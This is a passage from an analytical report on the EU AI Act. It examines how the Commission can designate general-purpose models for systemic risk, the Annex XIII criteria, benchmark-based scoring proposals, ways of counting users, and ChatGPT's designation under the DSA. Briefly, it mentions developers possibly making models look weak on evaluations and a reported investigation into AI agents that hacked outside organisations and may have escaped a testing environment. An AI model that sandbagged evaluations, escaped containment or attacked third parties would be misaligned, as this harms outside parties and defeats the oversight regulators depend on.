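The presumption does not apply to models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. In practice, efficient models such as Kimi K2.5 are therefore subject to the extra duties only if the Commission designates them.

The legal basis is Article 51(1)(b), reproduced on the page *EU AI Act*. It covers a model that the Commission finds, having regard to the criteria in Annex XIII, to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", the provision on high-impact capabilities. Article 52(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, says the Commission "may" designate such a model, whereas the DSA requires it to designate any service that reaches the DSA's user threshold.

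### Qualified alerts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. According to the recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page, the panel should use these alerts to tell the AI Office about models that should "possibly" be classified as systemic-risk models. The panel therefore doesn't have to prove that a model belongs in that category, and the Commission can decline to follow its advice.

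Article 90 lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. Oddly, Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, regardless of how the model came to its attention.

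Alerts could be particularly useful below the compute threshold, where the Commission receives no notifications. Many of the strongest models there are open-weight, so panel members could download and test them without the developer's help.

### The seven criteria

Springflod's *Annex XIII* page reproduces the seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". Five concern capability and two concern reach:

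| Point | What the Commission considers | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Capability, indirectly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens | Capability, indirectly |
| (c) | Training compute, or a combination of substitutes such as estimated cost, time or energy use | Capability, indirectly |
| (d) | Types of input and output, and the state of the art for each type | Capability |
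| (e) | Benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability, most directly |
| (f) | High impact on the EU market due to reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

For a dense model, the number of parameters and the amount of training data largely determine the training compute, so the three measures overlap. They can diverge for a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B and was trained on nearly as much data, but its training used less than a tenth of the compute. The two models would therefore look similar under points (a) and (b), but DeepSeek-V3 would look much smaller under point (c).

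Point (d) refers to a separate state of the art for each modality (type of input or output, such as text or images). This helps with models that are hard to compare, since the Commission could compare a video generator with other video generators. Point (d) also mentions "biological sequences", presumably because a model that can design DNA or proteins raises different concerns from one that generates text. But a model that could only design DNA or proteins would probably not be general-purpose, so Annex XIII would not apply to it.

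Point (e) covers how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and what tools it can use. The European Commission says autonomy or tool use can be "decisive" in a designation. The criterion thus depends partly on how a developer sets a model up, because the same model can do more harm with a web browser and a command line than in a chat window.

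Points (f) and (g) concern the number of business users and end-users. A model with at least 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact due to its reach, but that is only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

Annex XIII does not weight its criteria or specify how many a model must meet. The recital on designation calls for an "overall assessment". A provider therefore can't calculate in advance whether its model qualifies, as a platform can by counting its users.

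The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria". This seems to let it weight the criteria, set a number of end-users or change the figure of 10,000. It is less clear whether "updating" would allow a new criterion, such as a tendency to deceive users.

### Measuring equivalent capability

Neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII explains how to show that a model's capabilities are "equivalent". The Joint Research Centre's pool of 15 outside experts, which also produced the study of compute thresholds, wrote two studies that could help.

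*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) recommends combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with a reference model's score. It suggests six benchmarks and demonstrates the method on four: MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).

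They ran 33 models on these four tests and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of results that best accounts for the differences between models. If M, G, L and H stand for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1, the formula is:

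Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference model, got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, for an overall score of 0.99 before rounding. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.83 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.52. If GPT-4o marked the boundary, DeepSeek-V3 would be in the systemic-risk class and Llama 3.1 405B would not. The compute presumption gives the opposite result, so the Commission might need Annex XIII in a case like this.

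However, the result depends heavily on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek-V3 is not one of those two. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their choice of GPT-4o arbitrary and leave the choice of reference model to the regulator. The method can rank models, but the Commission would still have to decide how close to the top counts as "equivalent".

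The study proposes testing in stages to save money. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, and one that passes must reach 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH-level-5 before anyone runs the more expensive programming tests. These percentages are only illustrative. Llama 3.1 405B would fail the second stage because it scored 36 percent on GPQA-diamond.

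The ranking was fairly stable. Removing any one benchmark, or adding random errors of around 5 percentage points to the results, reversed the order of only about 4 percent of model pairs. But small errors could change the outcome near the boundary. Mistral Large scored 0.94, so another two percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have taken it past GPT-4o.

The study's data also contain some large errors. DeepSeek-R1, a leading reasoning model, came third from last because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. It got 7 percent on GPQA-diamond, a multiple-choice test where guessing would yield about 25 percent. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, supposedly got 73 percent on the hard mathematics test, well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 57 percent. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the exercise as a proof of concept with "many known failures" and say a real version would have to be much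 more rigorous. Their stability tests can't detect such errors, because a ranking can be stable and still misplace a model.

The single weighted score accounted for only 69 percent of the variation in results, so two models with the same score can have quite different strengths. The benchmarks also become outdated quickly, and HumanEval may already have been too easy to distinguish the best models by May 2025. The study recommends updating the tests and the boundary every six months.

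Finally, a developer might try to make its model look weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputational damage to discourage this, and they would use the regulator's own result if it were substantially better than the developer's. The Commission could easily check an open-weight model itself, but it would need the provider to give it access to a closed one.

### What safety benchmarks can add

Average capability may be the wrong thing to measure if a model is unusually good at something dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that a model well behind the leaders could still help somebody carry out a cyberattack. It proposes classifying models by a combination of general capability and harmful tendencies, using safety benchmarks to measure those tendencies in areas such as cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

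When the study appeared, these tests were not ready to support a legal decision on their own. Vanschoren describes the cybersecurity tests as quite mature but the tests for manipulation and loss of control as early-stage. Many safety benchmarks cover only narrow topics, and some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Fixed tests may also miss dangers that experts find by attacking a model in new ways, so the study recommends using both fixed tests and expert attacks.

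To limit costs, the proposal would first give every model a general capability test, along with cheap checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored low and showed no warning signs would generally skip the detailed safety tests, unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field such as medicine. This is a weakness, because a mediocre model that was unusually capable in virology could skip the tests that would reveal that capability.

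Annex XIII also leaves unclear how much weight harmful tendencies can have. Point (e) refers to evaluations "of capabilities". A test of whether a model can find software flaws clearly qualifies, but a test of whether it refuses to attack a hospital measures its safeguards. The Commission does not let a provider rebut the presumption by pointing to good safeguards, so it would be inconsistent to treat poor safeguards as proof of advanced capabilities. Poor safeguards could still be relevant to a model's impact.

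### Can reach alone justify a designation?

Suppose that a model is no better than GPT-4 was in 2023, but 50,000 European businesses use it. The case for letting the Commission designate it runs as follows:

1. Article 51(1)(b) requires equivalent "capabilities or an impact", and "or" normally introduces an alternative.
2. A model can have an impact through its reach, since point (f) of Annex XIII refers to a "high impact on the internal market due to its reach".
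3. Recital 111, in the European Commission's copy, supports this reading. A model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".
4. The Commission may therefore designate the model because of its reach, whatever its capabilities.

The case against begins with the definition of systemic risk:

1. The Commission can designate a model only "as presenting systemic risks".
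2. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Reach comes later in the definition, as one way in which such a risk can have a significant impact.
3. Recital 111 also states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".
4. A widely used model without such capabilities therefore presents no systemic risk in the Act's sense, and the Commission may not designate it.

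Recital 111 cannot settle the matter. Its statement about high capabilities and its alternative based on reach are in the same sentence, so each side can quote half of it. Recitals are also not binding. They can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they cannot override an article's wording. Here the articles themselves support different readings, and an annex is as binding as an article.

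EU lawyers have standard methods for resolving such conflicts. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which concerns a different part of the AI Act's regime, lists the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding provisions and the purpose of the law. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a court should read a provision in a way that gives it practical effect.

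The ordinary meaning of Article 51(1)(b) favours designation for reach alone, although the wording is awkward because it refers to an impact equivalent to what point (a) sets out, and point (a) mentions no impact apart from "high impact capabilities". The surrounding provisions favour the opposite reading, because the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) applies throughout the Act. *Effet utile* counts against a strict version of that argument, because the words "or an impact" would add nothing if a model always had to match the most advanced ones.

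An intermediate reading fits the text best. The Commission could use a model's impact to make up for a small shortfall in capability, but not a large one. A model a few months behind the leaders with 50,000 business customers could then qualify, while the model at GPT-4's level could not. One objection is that Article 3(64) requires a model to "match or exceed" the leaders, which even a model slightly behind them strictly does not do. But Article 51(1)(b) would have little purpose if it covered only models that already met the condition in point (a), so the legislators must have meant "equivalent" to allow some leeway.

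The Commission's guidance does not settle whether impact alone can be enough for designation. Its answers to common questions describe a qualifying model as having capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This clarifies the awkward comparison in Article 51(1)(b), since the Commission would compare one model's impact with another's, but it keeps the "or" without explaining it.

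The Commission's position on rebuttals, however, lets a provider escape the extra duties by showing that its model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. If weaker capabilities are enough to take a model out of the systemic-risk class, it would be hard to justify putting it back in because of customer numbers alone.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, offer the most detailed argument for counting reach. They are researchers in AI and language technology, not lawyers. They think the Act allows the Commission to consider reach, and they propose it as "one criterion amongst others". They quote another recital, under which systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. This supports giving reach some weight, but it does not establish that reach alone is enough to create a systemic risk.

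Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view may have little effect on each person but a noticeable effect on a society where millions use it. They stress that any reasonably capable model can cause this harm. That may be a good reason to regulate popular models, but it weakens their legal argument, because Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" high-impact capabilities, and a risk that any reasonably capable model can create does not fit that definition. They quote the article in support of counting reach but do not address those words.

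The legal scholar Palumbo uses an account of how a model's risks spread to explain why a model with few direct customers can pose a systemic risk, but leaves open whether a weak model with many customers can pose one.

Proportionality also requires the extra duties to suit the risk. Röttger and colleagues compared these duties with the risks from a model's reach, using the third draft of the code of practice that providers can follow to comply with the Act. Some measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, would do little about political bias, but most were general enough to apply. For example, a provider could include tests for bias in its risk reports. The partial mismatch weakens the case for designating a model because of its reach but doesn't defeat it.

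A designation based on reach alone would probably be vulnerable in court. The Commission could defend a designation much more easily if it used reach to support evidence that the model is close to the most advanced ones.

### Reasons, proportionality and court review

The word "may" lets the Commission choose whether to designate a model, but not with complete freedom. Article 52(4) sets out no procedure for hearing the provider first. General EU law fills much of this gap by requiring the Commission to hear a company before taking an individual decision against it, give reasons, and act proportionately.

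The Commission's duty to give reasons is especially important here because Annex XIII lists seven criteria without weighting them. There is no calculation for a provider to check, so it needs to know which facts persuaded the Commission and why they outweighed the others. Annex XIII requires the Commission to take the criteria into account, so a decision that relied on one impressive benchmark result and ignored the other criteria would be open to legal challenge.

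The provider can ask the General Court to annul the designation. EU courts usually leave complex technical judgments to the Commission, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and capable of supporting its conclusion. If the Commission relied on a test like the one that put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of the ranking, a provider could win by showing that the test was faulty, without asking the judges to decide how capable its model is.

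The principle of equal treatment could also limit the Commission's discretion. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, for example, are both below the compute threshold and have similar capability scores. If the Commission designated only one of them, it would need an objective reason, such as a large difference in autonomy or in the number of users.

### Reassessment after six months

A provider must wait six months after a designation decision before asking the Commission to reassess it. Under Article 52(5), the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but does not have to reassess the model. If it does and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months from that decision before asking again. For a designation on 1 March 2027, the provider could make its first request on 1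 September 2027. If the Commission maintained the designation on 1 December 2027, the provider could make its next request on 1 June 2028.

Because a request for reassessment must give new reasons, a provider can't use it to correct a mistake in the original decision. It has to challenge the mistake in court, normally within two months, long before it can request a reassessment. A provider that waits for the reassessment may therefore lose its chance to contest the original evidence.

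The provider's best new reason for ending the designation will often be that other companies have released better models. If the Commission based the designation partly on reach, a large loss of customers could also count. But the provider has no right to removal once the model falls below a fixed threshold, whereas the Commission must end a platform's designation after a full year below 45 million users.

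### No known designation so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Annex XIII. Its August decision on ChatGPT was under the DSA and concerned the service, not the models behind it. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first test of the Commission's enforcement powers over models concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents hacked outside organisations. That investigation is about the companies' conduct and whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment.

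The lack of a public designation does not prove that the Commission considers every model below the compute threshold safe. It gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, and it may be gathering evidence or talking to providers privately. Still, Erben and colleagues' reply to Hooker will remain weak until the Commission uses its power to designate such models, or at least explains why it has not designated ones such as Kimi K2.5.

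## Business users and end users as measures of a model's reach

Springflod's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the two reach criteria in Annex XIII. Under point (f), the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has been "made available" to 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU. Point (g) lists only "the number of registered end-users".

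The presumption of high impact at 10,000 business users settles only one of seven criteria and, unlike the presumption for training compute, does not classify the model. A provider that reaches 10,000 European business users has no extra duties unless the Commission designates the model, and it does not have to tell the Commission that it has reached that number. A model with 9,000 business users can still be designated, because the Commission can find a high impact without relying on the presumption.

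A provider can probably contest the presumption, but the Act does not set out how. Article 52(2) allows a rebuttal only for models that meet the condition on high-impact capabilities. The provider would have to make its case when the Commission hears it before designating the model, for example by showing that few of the businesses ever used the model.

The AI Act does not define "registered business user". The term most naturally means a business with an account, and the words "made available" suggest that the business counts even if it never uses the model. Point (f) also sets no time period, so a company that opened an account in 2024 and then stopped using it might still count in 2027. Point (g) sets neither a threshold nor a time period, and unlike point (f) it is not limited to the EU. The Commission would presumably still concentrate on European users, because the Act is about risks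 to the EU.

Ten thousand business users is a very low threshold for wide use. The EU has more than 30 million businesses, so a model can meet it by reaching fewer than one in 3,000 of them. The DSA's threshold, by comparison, is one in ten people in the EU. The 10,000 figure makes more sense in the law it comes from, where it serves a different purpose.

### What the DMA counts business users for

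Under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a service with at least 10,000 active business users a year and 45 million active end users a month is presumed to be an "important gateway" through which businesses reach end users. Being such a gateway is one of the conditions for being a gatekeeper.

Both numbers are necessary because a gateway connects businesses with end users. A video service with 60 million viewers and 200 studios supplying its films would be popular, but few businesses would depend on it to find customers. The 45 million figure measures how widely people use a service, while the 10,000 figure can be low because it is only needed to confirm that a fair number of businesses use the service too.

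The Digital Markets Act defines a business user as a person or company that uses a service commercially or professionally to provide goods or services to end users. Everyone else who uses the service is an end user, including a company that uses it for its own needs. If the same definition applied to AI models, business users would include a start-up that sells a tutoring app built on a model, but probably not a factory whose managers use the model to write up their meetings.

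The annex to the DMA defines an "active" business user separately for each kind of service. On a marketplace, the business must have listed an item or made a sale during the year. For an operating system or a virtual assistant, the annex counts developers who offered software for it. An advertiser counts if at least one of its advertisements appeared. For a search engine, a business only needs to have a website in the index, so it can count as an active user without knowing it.

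Each business account counts as one business user. If a service has no such accounts, its operator counts companies instead. For end users, the preferred figures under the annex are those for logged-in users, because they contain fewer duplicates. If people also use the service without logging in, the annex requires a second figure, based for example on IP addresses or cookies. The operator must explain its method and any risk of overcounting or undercounting.

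The AI Act uses the figure of 10,000 business users, but it sets no yearly period, has no test of activity, and does not also require a large number of end users.

### How a separate tier became two lines in an annex

The Spanish presidency of the Council set out its ideas for the AI Act in *Preparation for the trilogue* (Council of the European Union, 2023), a note of 17 October to the member states' representatives, while the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text. The presidency suggested duties for all "foundation models", as people then called general-purpose models, and more duties for "very capable" ones, which it would identify mainly by training compute. It also suggested separate duties for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale".

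A system would be in this last group if it had "[10 000] registered business users (i.e. developers) or [45 million] registered end users". The square brackets mark figures that negotiators had not yet agreed. The provider would have to let approved outside experts attack the system to find weaknesses, and would have to assess and mitigate its risks. It could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks that come with wide adoption.

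The DMA uses the same two numbers, but it requires both to be met and counts active users, whereas the presidency would have required only one and counted registered users. The presidency also specified that business users meant developers. Ten thousand developers who each build a product on a system could bring it to millions of people, so the figure is a reasonable sign of reach if it counts only developers. The final Act leaves out the words "i.e. developers", so a bakery that uses its account to write menus may count as much as a software company. The ordinary meaning of "business user" favours this wider reading, although the Act's definition of systemic risk gives some support to counting only developers, because it refers to harm spreading across the value chain.

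The presidency expected counting users to be straightforward for systems that developers access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. For systems distributed as a "library", which customers run themselves, it acknowledged the need to develop a method. It also suggested measuring a foundation model's impact by the number of high-risk AI applications built on it, which would have required providers of those applications to name the underlying model when registering them. The number of applications would have been a better measure of how much depends on a model than the number of accounts, but it is not among the criteria in Annex XIII.

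On 24 October, the day of the next negotiating session, the industry group European AI Forum and three AI companies responded with *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). It describes the same third tier for widespread systems, with thresholds for business or retail users. The forum objected that a fixed metric would need constant updating and be easy to circumvent. Its detailed criticism was about compute, but a count of accounts would also be easy to circumvent, because a provider could keep its own customer list short by selling through a few large resellers.

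Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models in early November, under pressure from their own AI companies. On 19 November the Commission offered a softer text, which would initially have used compute alone to measure systemic risk.

A second Council of the European Union note titled *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), dated 28 November, again used reach as a criterion. The presidency now proposed to classify a model, rather than a system, if it had high-impact capabilities or "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". The law would presume high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP and a significant impact at 10,000 registered business users. Providers would have had two weeks to notify the Commission after meeting either condition, and could have tried to rebut the classification.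 The draft dropped the figure of 45 million end users, perhaps because people register with products and not with the models inside them. An annex listed criteria for individual designations, but these concerned size, cost and benchmark results, not reach.

Brussels Signal's *Spain working to rescue EU AI regulation amid French revolt* (2023) reported that strict controls would apply to a model that crossed either of two thresholds, one for users and one for training data. The second threshold was actually for compute, but the report was right that crossing either was enough. If this version had become law, a mediocre model with 10,000 business accounts would have had the same duties as the most advanced models in the world, unless its provider could rebut the classification.

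Nine days later, only compute still led to automatic classification in the negotiators' compromise, and the number of business users had moved to a new annex of criteria for individual decisions, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The compute threshold had also fallen to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the previous figure, so the negotiators may have traded one change for the other. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the political agreement of 8 December, lists both the presumption at 10,000 business users and the number of registered end-users among the factors the Commission may consider.

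| Text | What it covers | Business users | End users | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMA (2022) | A platform service | 10,000 active in a year | And 45 million active in a month | Presumption that the service is an important gateway |
| Draft of 17 October 2023 | A general-purpose AI system | 10,000 registered developers | Or 45 million registered | Extra duties, with a possible exemption |
| Draft of 28 November 2023 | A general-purpose AI model | 10,000 registered | No criterion | Presumption of significant impact, enough to classify the model |
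| AI Act (2024) | A general-purpose AI model | 10,000 registered | Registered, with no figure | Presumption of high impact, one criterion of seven |

This history weakens the argument that the Commission can designate a model for its reach alone, because the negotiators had a text that clearly allowed this and chose another.

The KI Bundesverband (2023), a German AI industry association, described the number of business users as a more robust and durable criterion than compute, partly because models were becoming smaller and needed less hardware. Better algorithms do not make a user count obsolete, but as more businesses adopt AI, more models will pass 10,000 business users, including unremarkable ones. That threshold will therefore also become outdated unless the Commission raises it.

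### The Joint Research Centre's proposal

In their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger and colleagues propose counting use instead of registrations. They define a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly, by giving it an input to which it responds. This includes people who type a question into a chatbot, but not those who read an AI-written article or whose spam filter runs on a model. The DSA counts people who merely see content on a platform, but Röttger and colleagues think a similar rule for models would include practically every internet user and make the measure useless.

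Under their proposal, any organisation that gives enough people access to a model, whether or not it developed the model, would report up to three figures for it each month:

- the number of registered people who sent it more than N requests through an interface, such as a website or app;
- the number of IP addresses from which unregistered people sent more than N requests through an interface;
- the number of API users who sent more than N requests.

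The regulator would choose N, and Röttger and colleagues recommend a value above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. If 10 million people use a model in a month and 6 million of them send only one or two requests, setting N at 2 gives a count of 4 million.

The API figure counts users rather than API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) or requests, because one user can create many keys and send any number of requests. It can still greatly understate a model's reach, since a single API user may be a company whose app has a million users. Under the proposal, the company would report how many people use its app, and the regulator would add up all the reports on the same model and compare the total with a trigger. Röttger and colleagues expect the trigger to be in the millions, and would treat the reach of a model that met it as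 contributing to systemic risk.

A second, much lower threshold would determine who has to report. Röttger and colleagues suggest it might be in the thousands of users, which they think would bring in hundreds of organisations. Many of these would be companies that only host somebody else's model or build products on it, and would not be model providers under the AI Act. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require monthly reports from such companies. If it does not, the proposal would need new legislation or have to rely on companies volunteering their figures.

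Röttger and colleagues reject the use of public data, although it would avoid this problem. Anyone can look up how often people have downloaded a model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, or how often the press has mentioned it. These numbers indicate popularity but do not measure how many people in the EU used the model last month. A single download may serve one student or an app with a million users. Closed models have no downloads to count, and a company could easily inflate its mentions on social media.

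One problem with surveys is that people generally know which product they use but not which model or version is behind it, and the AI Act regulates models. A regulator would also need a large survey every month. For example, a model with 2 million users in the EU reaches about 0.4 percent of the population. A survey of 10,000 people would find around 44 users, and chance alone could move the resulting estimate between 1.4 and 2.6 million.

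Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can set the thresholds yet. Very little public information exists on how many organisations offer each model or how many people use it, and even less covers only the EU. They suggest starting the reports several months before the thresholds take effect and using the data to choose the numbers. Their reference to "millions" is therefore a rough expectation of the trigger's size, and would not help the Commission defend in court a choice of 5 million rather than 2 million.

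The count also depends on what the regulator treats as one model. Suppose a chatbot has 6 million users and its operator replaces the model behind it halfway through the year. If the new model comes from a new pre-training run, the Commission's guidelines suggest it is a different model, so its count starts at zero while the old model's count falls. If the new version is only an update, the two share a count. An operator that divides its users among several models could keep each model below the trigger, although a person who uses three of them would count once for each.

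### One customer with 50 million users, and 12,000 with none

Suppose a developer has a single business customer in the EU, a company that uses the model in a homework app with 50 million registered users. Under point (f), the model has one registered business user, well below the 10,000 needed for the presumption. Under point (g), it has no registered end-users if they must have registered with the developer, but 50 million if registering with a product that contains the model is enough. The second reading seems better, because most people use models only through products, and a count that excluded them would be a poor measure of the model's reach.

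The Joint Research Centre's method handles this case well if the company that runs the app reports its users. The developer reports one API user, and the company reports everyone who sent more than N requests that month. If 35 million people did so, the total is 35,000,001, far above a trigger of a few million. The developer may know only how many requests the app sends, not how many people send them, so the total depends on the company's report, which no company is currently required to make.

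If the app was general-purpose, the Spanish presidency's October draft would have made it a system at scale and given its operator the extra duties. Under the presidency's November draft, neither the app's users nor its operator's single account would have triggered any extra duties.

Suppose another developer offers free trial accounts and 12,000 small European firms sign up, but none of them ever sends a request. On its wording, point (f) applies, because the model has been available to more than 10,000 registered business users. The count would be zero under the Joint Research Centre's method, and also under an activity test like those in the DMA, most of which require the business to have done something during the year.

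The Commission would probably not designate the second model on this basis, since its provider could use logs to show that the accounts were dormant. But the provider would still have to disprove an impact the model never had, while the developer behind the homework app would face no presumption. Deleting the accounts might not help, because the model would still be one that "has been made available" to those firms.

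The Commission could fix the second problem fairly easily with a delegated act specifying that a business user counts only if it sent a minimum number of requests in the past year. The homework app is harder to address, because any sensible count of businesses would treat it as one customer, not 10,000. The Commission would have to give more weight to point (g) and decide that it includes the users of other companies' products.

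### Resellers and double counting

Many businesses get a model from a reseller. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers Anthropic's Claude models to Amazon's cloud customers. Point (f) does not specify who must make the model available or where the business must register, so a reseller's customers can count. If these customers did not count, a developer could avoid the presumption by selling only through cloud companies.

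Counting businesses that use a model through a cloud service makes duplicates more important. A developer might have 4,000 business customers of its own and 9,000 more who use its model through a cloud service. The total of 13,000 is enough for the presumption, but if 3,500 firms have both kinds of account, the true number is 9,500, which is too few. Finding the overlap requires comparing the two customer lists, and the developer and the cloud company may be competitors who would rather not share them.

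Corporate groups raise a similar question. If a retail group has 300 subsidiaries in the EU, each with its own account, the DMA's method gives 300 business users, while counting by group gives one. Forty such groups would pass the threshold under the first method, with 12,000 business users, but fall far below it under the second, with 40. The AI Act does not specify which method to use.

Röttger and colleagues recognise that their method would count some people more than once. The same person might use a model through two companies' products, or through both an interface and an API, and a business that runs an app would count as an API user in addition to the app's users. They consider the overall effect negligible. That seems right for the business, since one extra API user makes no difference to a total in the millions, but it is less convincing for people who use several products. If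 five popular apps run on the same model and each reports 3 million users, the total is 15 million, but the apps could share the same 3 million people. Nobody has the data to show how common such overlaps are.

The regulator could reduce the problem by setting a high trigger or estimating the overlap with occasional surveys. Matching individuals across companies would be more accurate, but the companies would have to share personal data about who uses which app, which is hard to justify for a better estimate of one criterion.

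### Open-weight models

Point (f) works worst for open-weight models. A company can download one, run it on its own servers and never register with the developer, so a model that half of Europe's banks used in this way could have no registered business users. The Spanish presidency had noted that systems distributed as a library needed their own counting method, but Annex XIII does not contain one.

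Röttger and colleagues would count some users of open-weight models. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others would report its users, and so would an employer that offers the model to enough of its staff on an internal website. They would not count people who run a model only for themselves, because they expect them to be too few to matter.

Modified copies complicate the count further. Developers often fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result under a new name. Under the Commission's guidelines, few of these changes are large enough to create a new model, so the people who use the copies should generally count towards the original. The companies that host the copies would have to know which model each one came from and report it correctly.

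Even if a regulator counted an open-weight model's users accurately, the developer would learn the number from the regulator and could not reduce it by withdrawing a product or closing accounts, because copies would remain on other companies' servers. A developer of a closed model can at least see its customers and turn them away.

A low number of registered business users would not be evidence that an open-weight model below the compute threshold has low reach. The Commission would have to obtain user figures from the companies that host the model or rely on the capability criteria.

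## ChatGPT: one product under both triggers

ChatGPT was less than five months old when the Commission made its first DSA designations in April 2023. A Commission official said at the time that future AI legislation was more likely than the DSA to cover it, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. The official thought the DSA would matter only if a company linked a system like ChatGPT to a very large platform or search engine, such as YouTube or Bing.

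That was a reasonable view of a chatbot that answered mostly from its training. In October 2024, however, OpenAI launched a search feature that lets ChatGPT fetch current information from the web and link to its sources. The feature's audience in the EU grew quickly:

| Period | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
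| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Announced in April 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

All the figures are OpenAI's own. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reports the first two, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives the latest.

The search feature probably passed 45 million users well before its published average did. If its audience grew by the same amount each month from 11 million in October 2024, it would have reached about 70 million by March 2025 to average 41.3 million. Using a six-month average delays the point at which a growing service crosses the threshold, and also the point at which a shrinking one falls below it.

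### Ten months between the figure and the decision

OpenAI published a figure of 120.4 million monthly ChatGPT users on 22 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. The Commission designated ChatGPT 313 days later, on 31 August 2026, whereas it had taken 67 days to designate Amazon.

ChatGPT's user numbers were far above the threshold, so they can't explain the delay. The harder question was what kind of service ChatGPT is. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025) describes the Commission's choice between treating search as a distinct service and treating it as part of the whole chatbot. GDN Online reported that a Commission spokesman said language models could fall under the DSA but needed a "case-by-case" analysis. Officials also wanted input from national authorities,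 according to Digital Watch's *EU moves closer to decision on ChatGPT oversight*.

The Commission missed its target of finishing its assessment in the first quarter of 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had given members of the European Parliament that target on 2 February, according to Stieffatre, in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. On 21 April, *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* (Chandler, 2026) relayed a report by the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that a decision would come within days. A week later, OpenAI announced its new figure of about 159 million, and the Commission was still assessing the case (Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). The legal difficulty may account for the first few months, but it is less clear what happened between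 April and August.

The extra duties for ChatGPT begin in January 2027. Until then OpenAI has only the DSA's general duties for search engines, although the Commission pointed out during its assessment that the company could reduce risks voluntarily. If the Commission had moved as fast as it did with Amazon, it would have designated ChatGPT in late December 2025, and the extra duties would have begun in late April 2026.

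From January, OpenAI must reassess ChatGPT's systemic risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, in addition to the yearly risk assessment and audit. Laureline Lemoine, a lawyer who spoke to Jahangir, thinks this could slow feature releases in Europe if companies do not plan for it.

Some of the duties were written with older services in mind. OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 that companies across Europe could advertise in ChatGPT, so it will need a public database of those advertisements. It may also have to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling its users. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that someone must first work out when a chatbot's output counts as a recommendation under the DSA. An answer to "Which laptop should I buy?" looks like one, and the choice of which newspapers to cite might be one too.

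### Why the Commission called it a search engine

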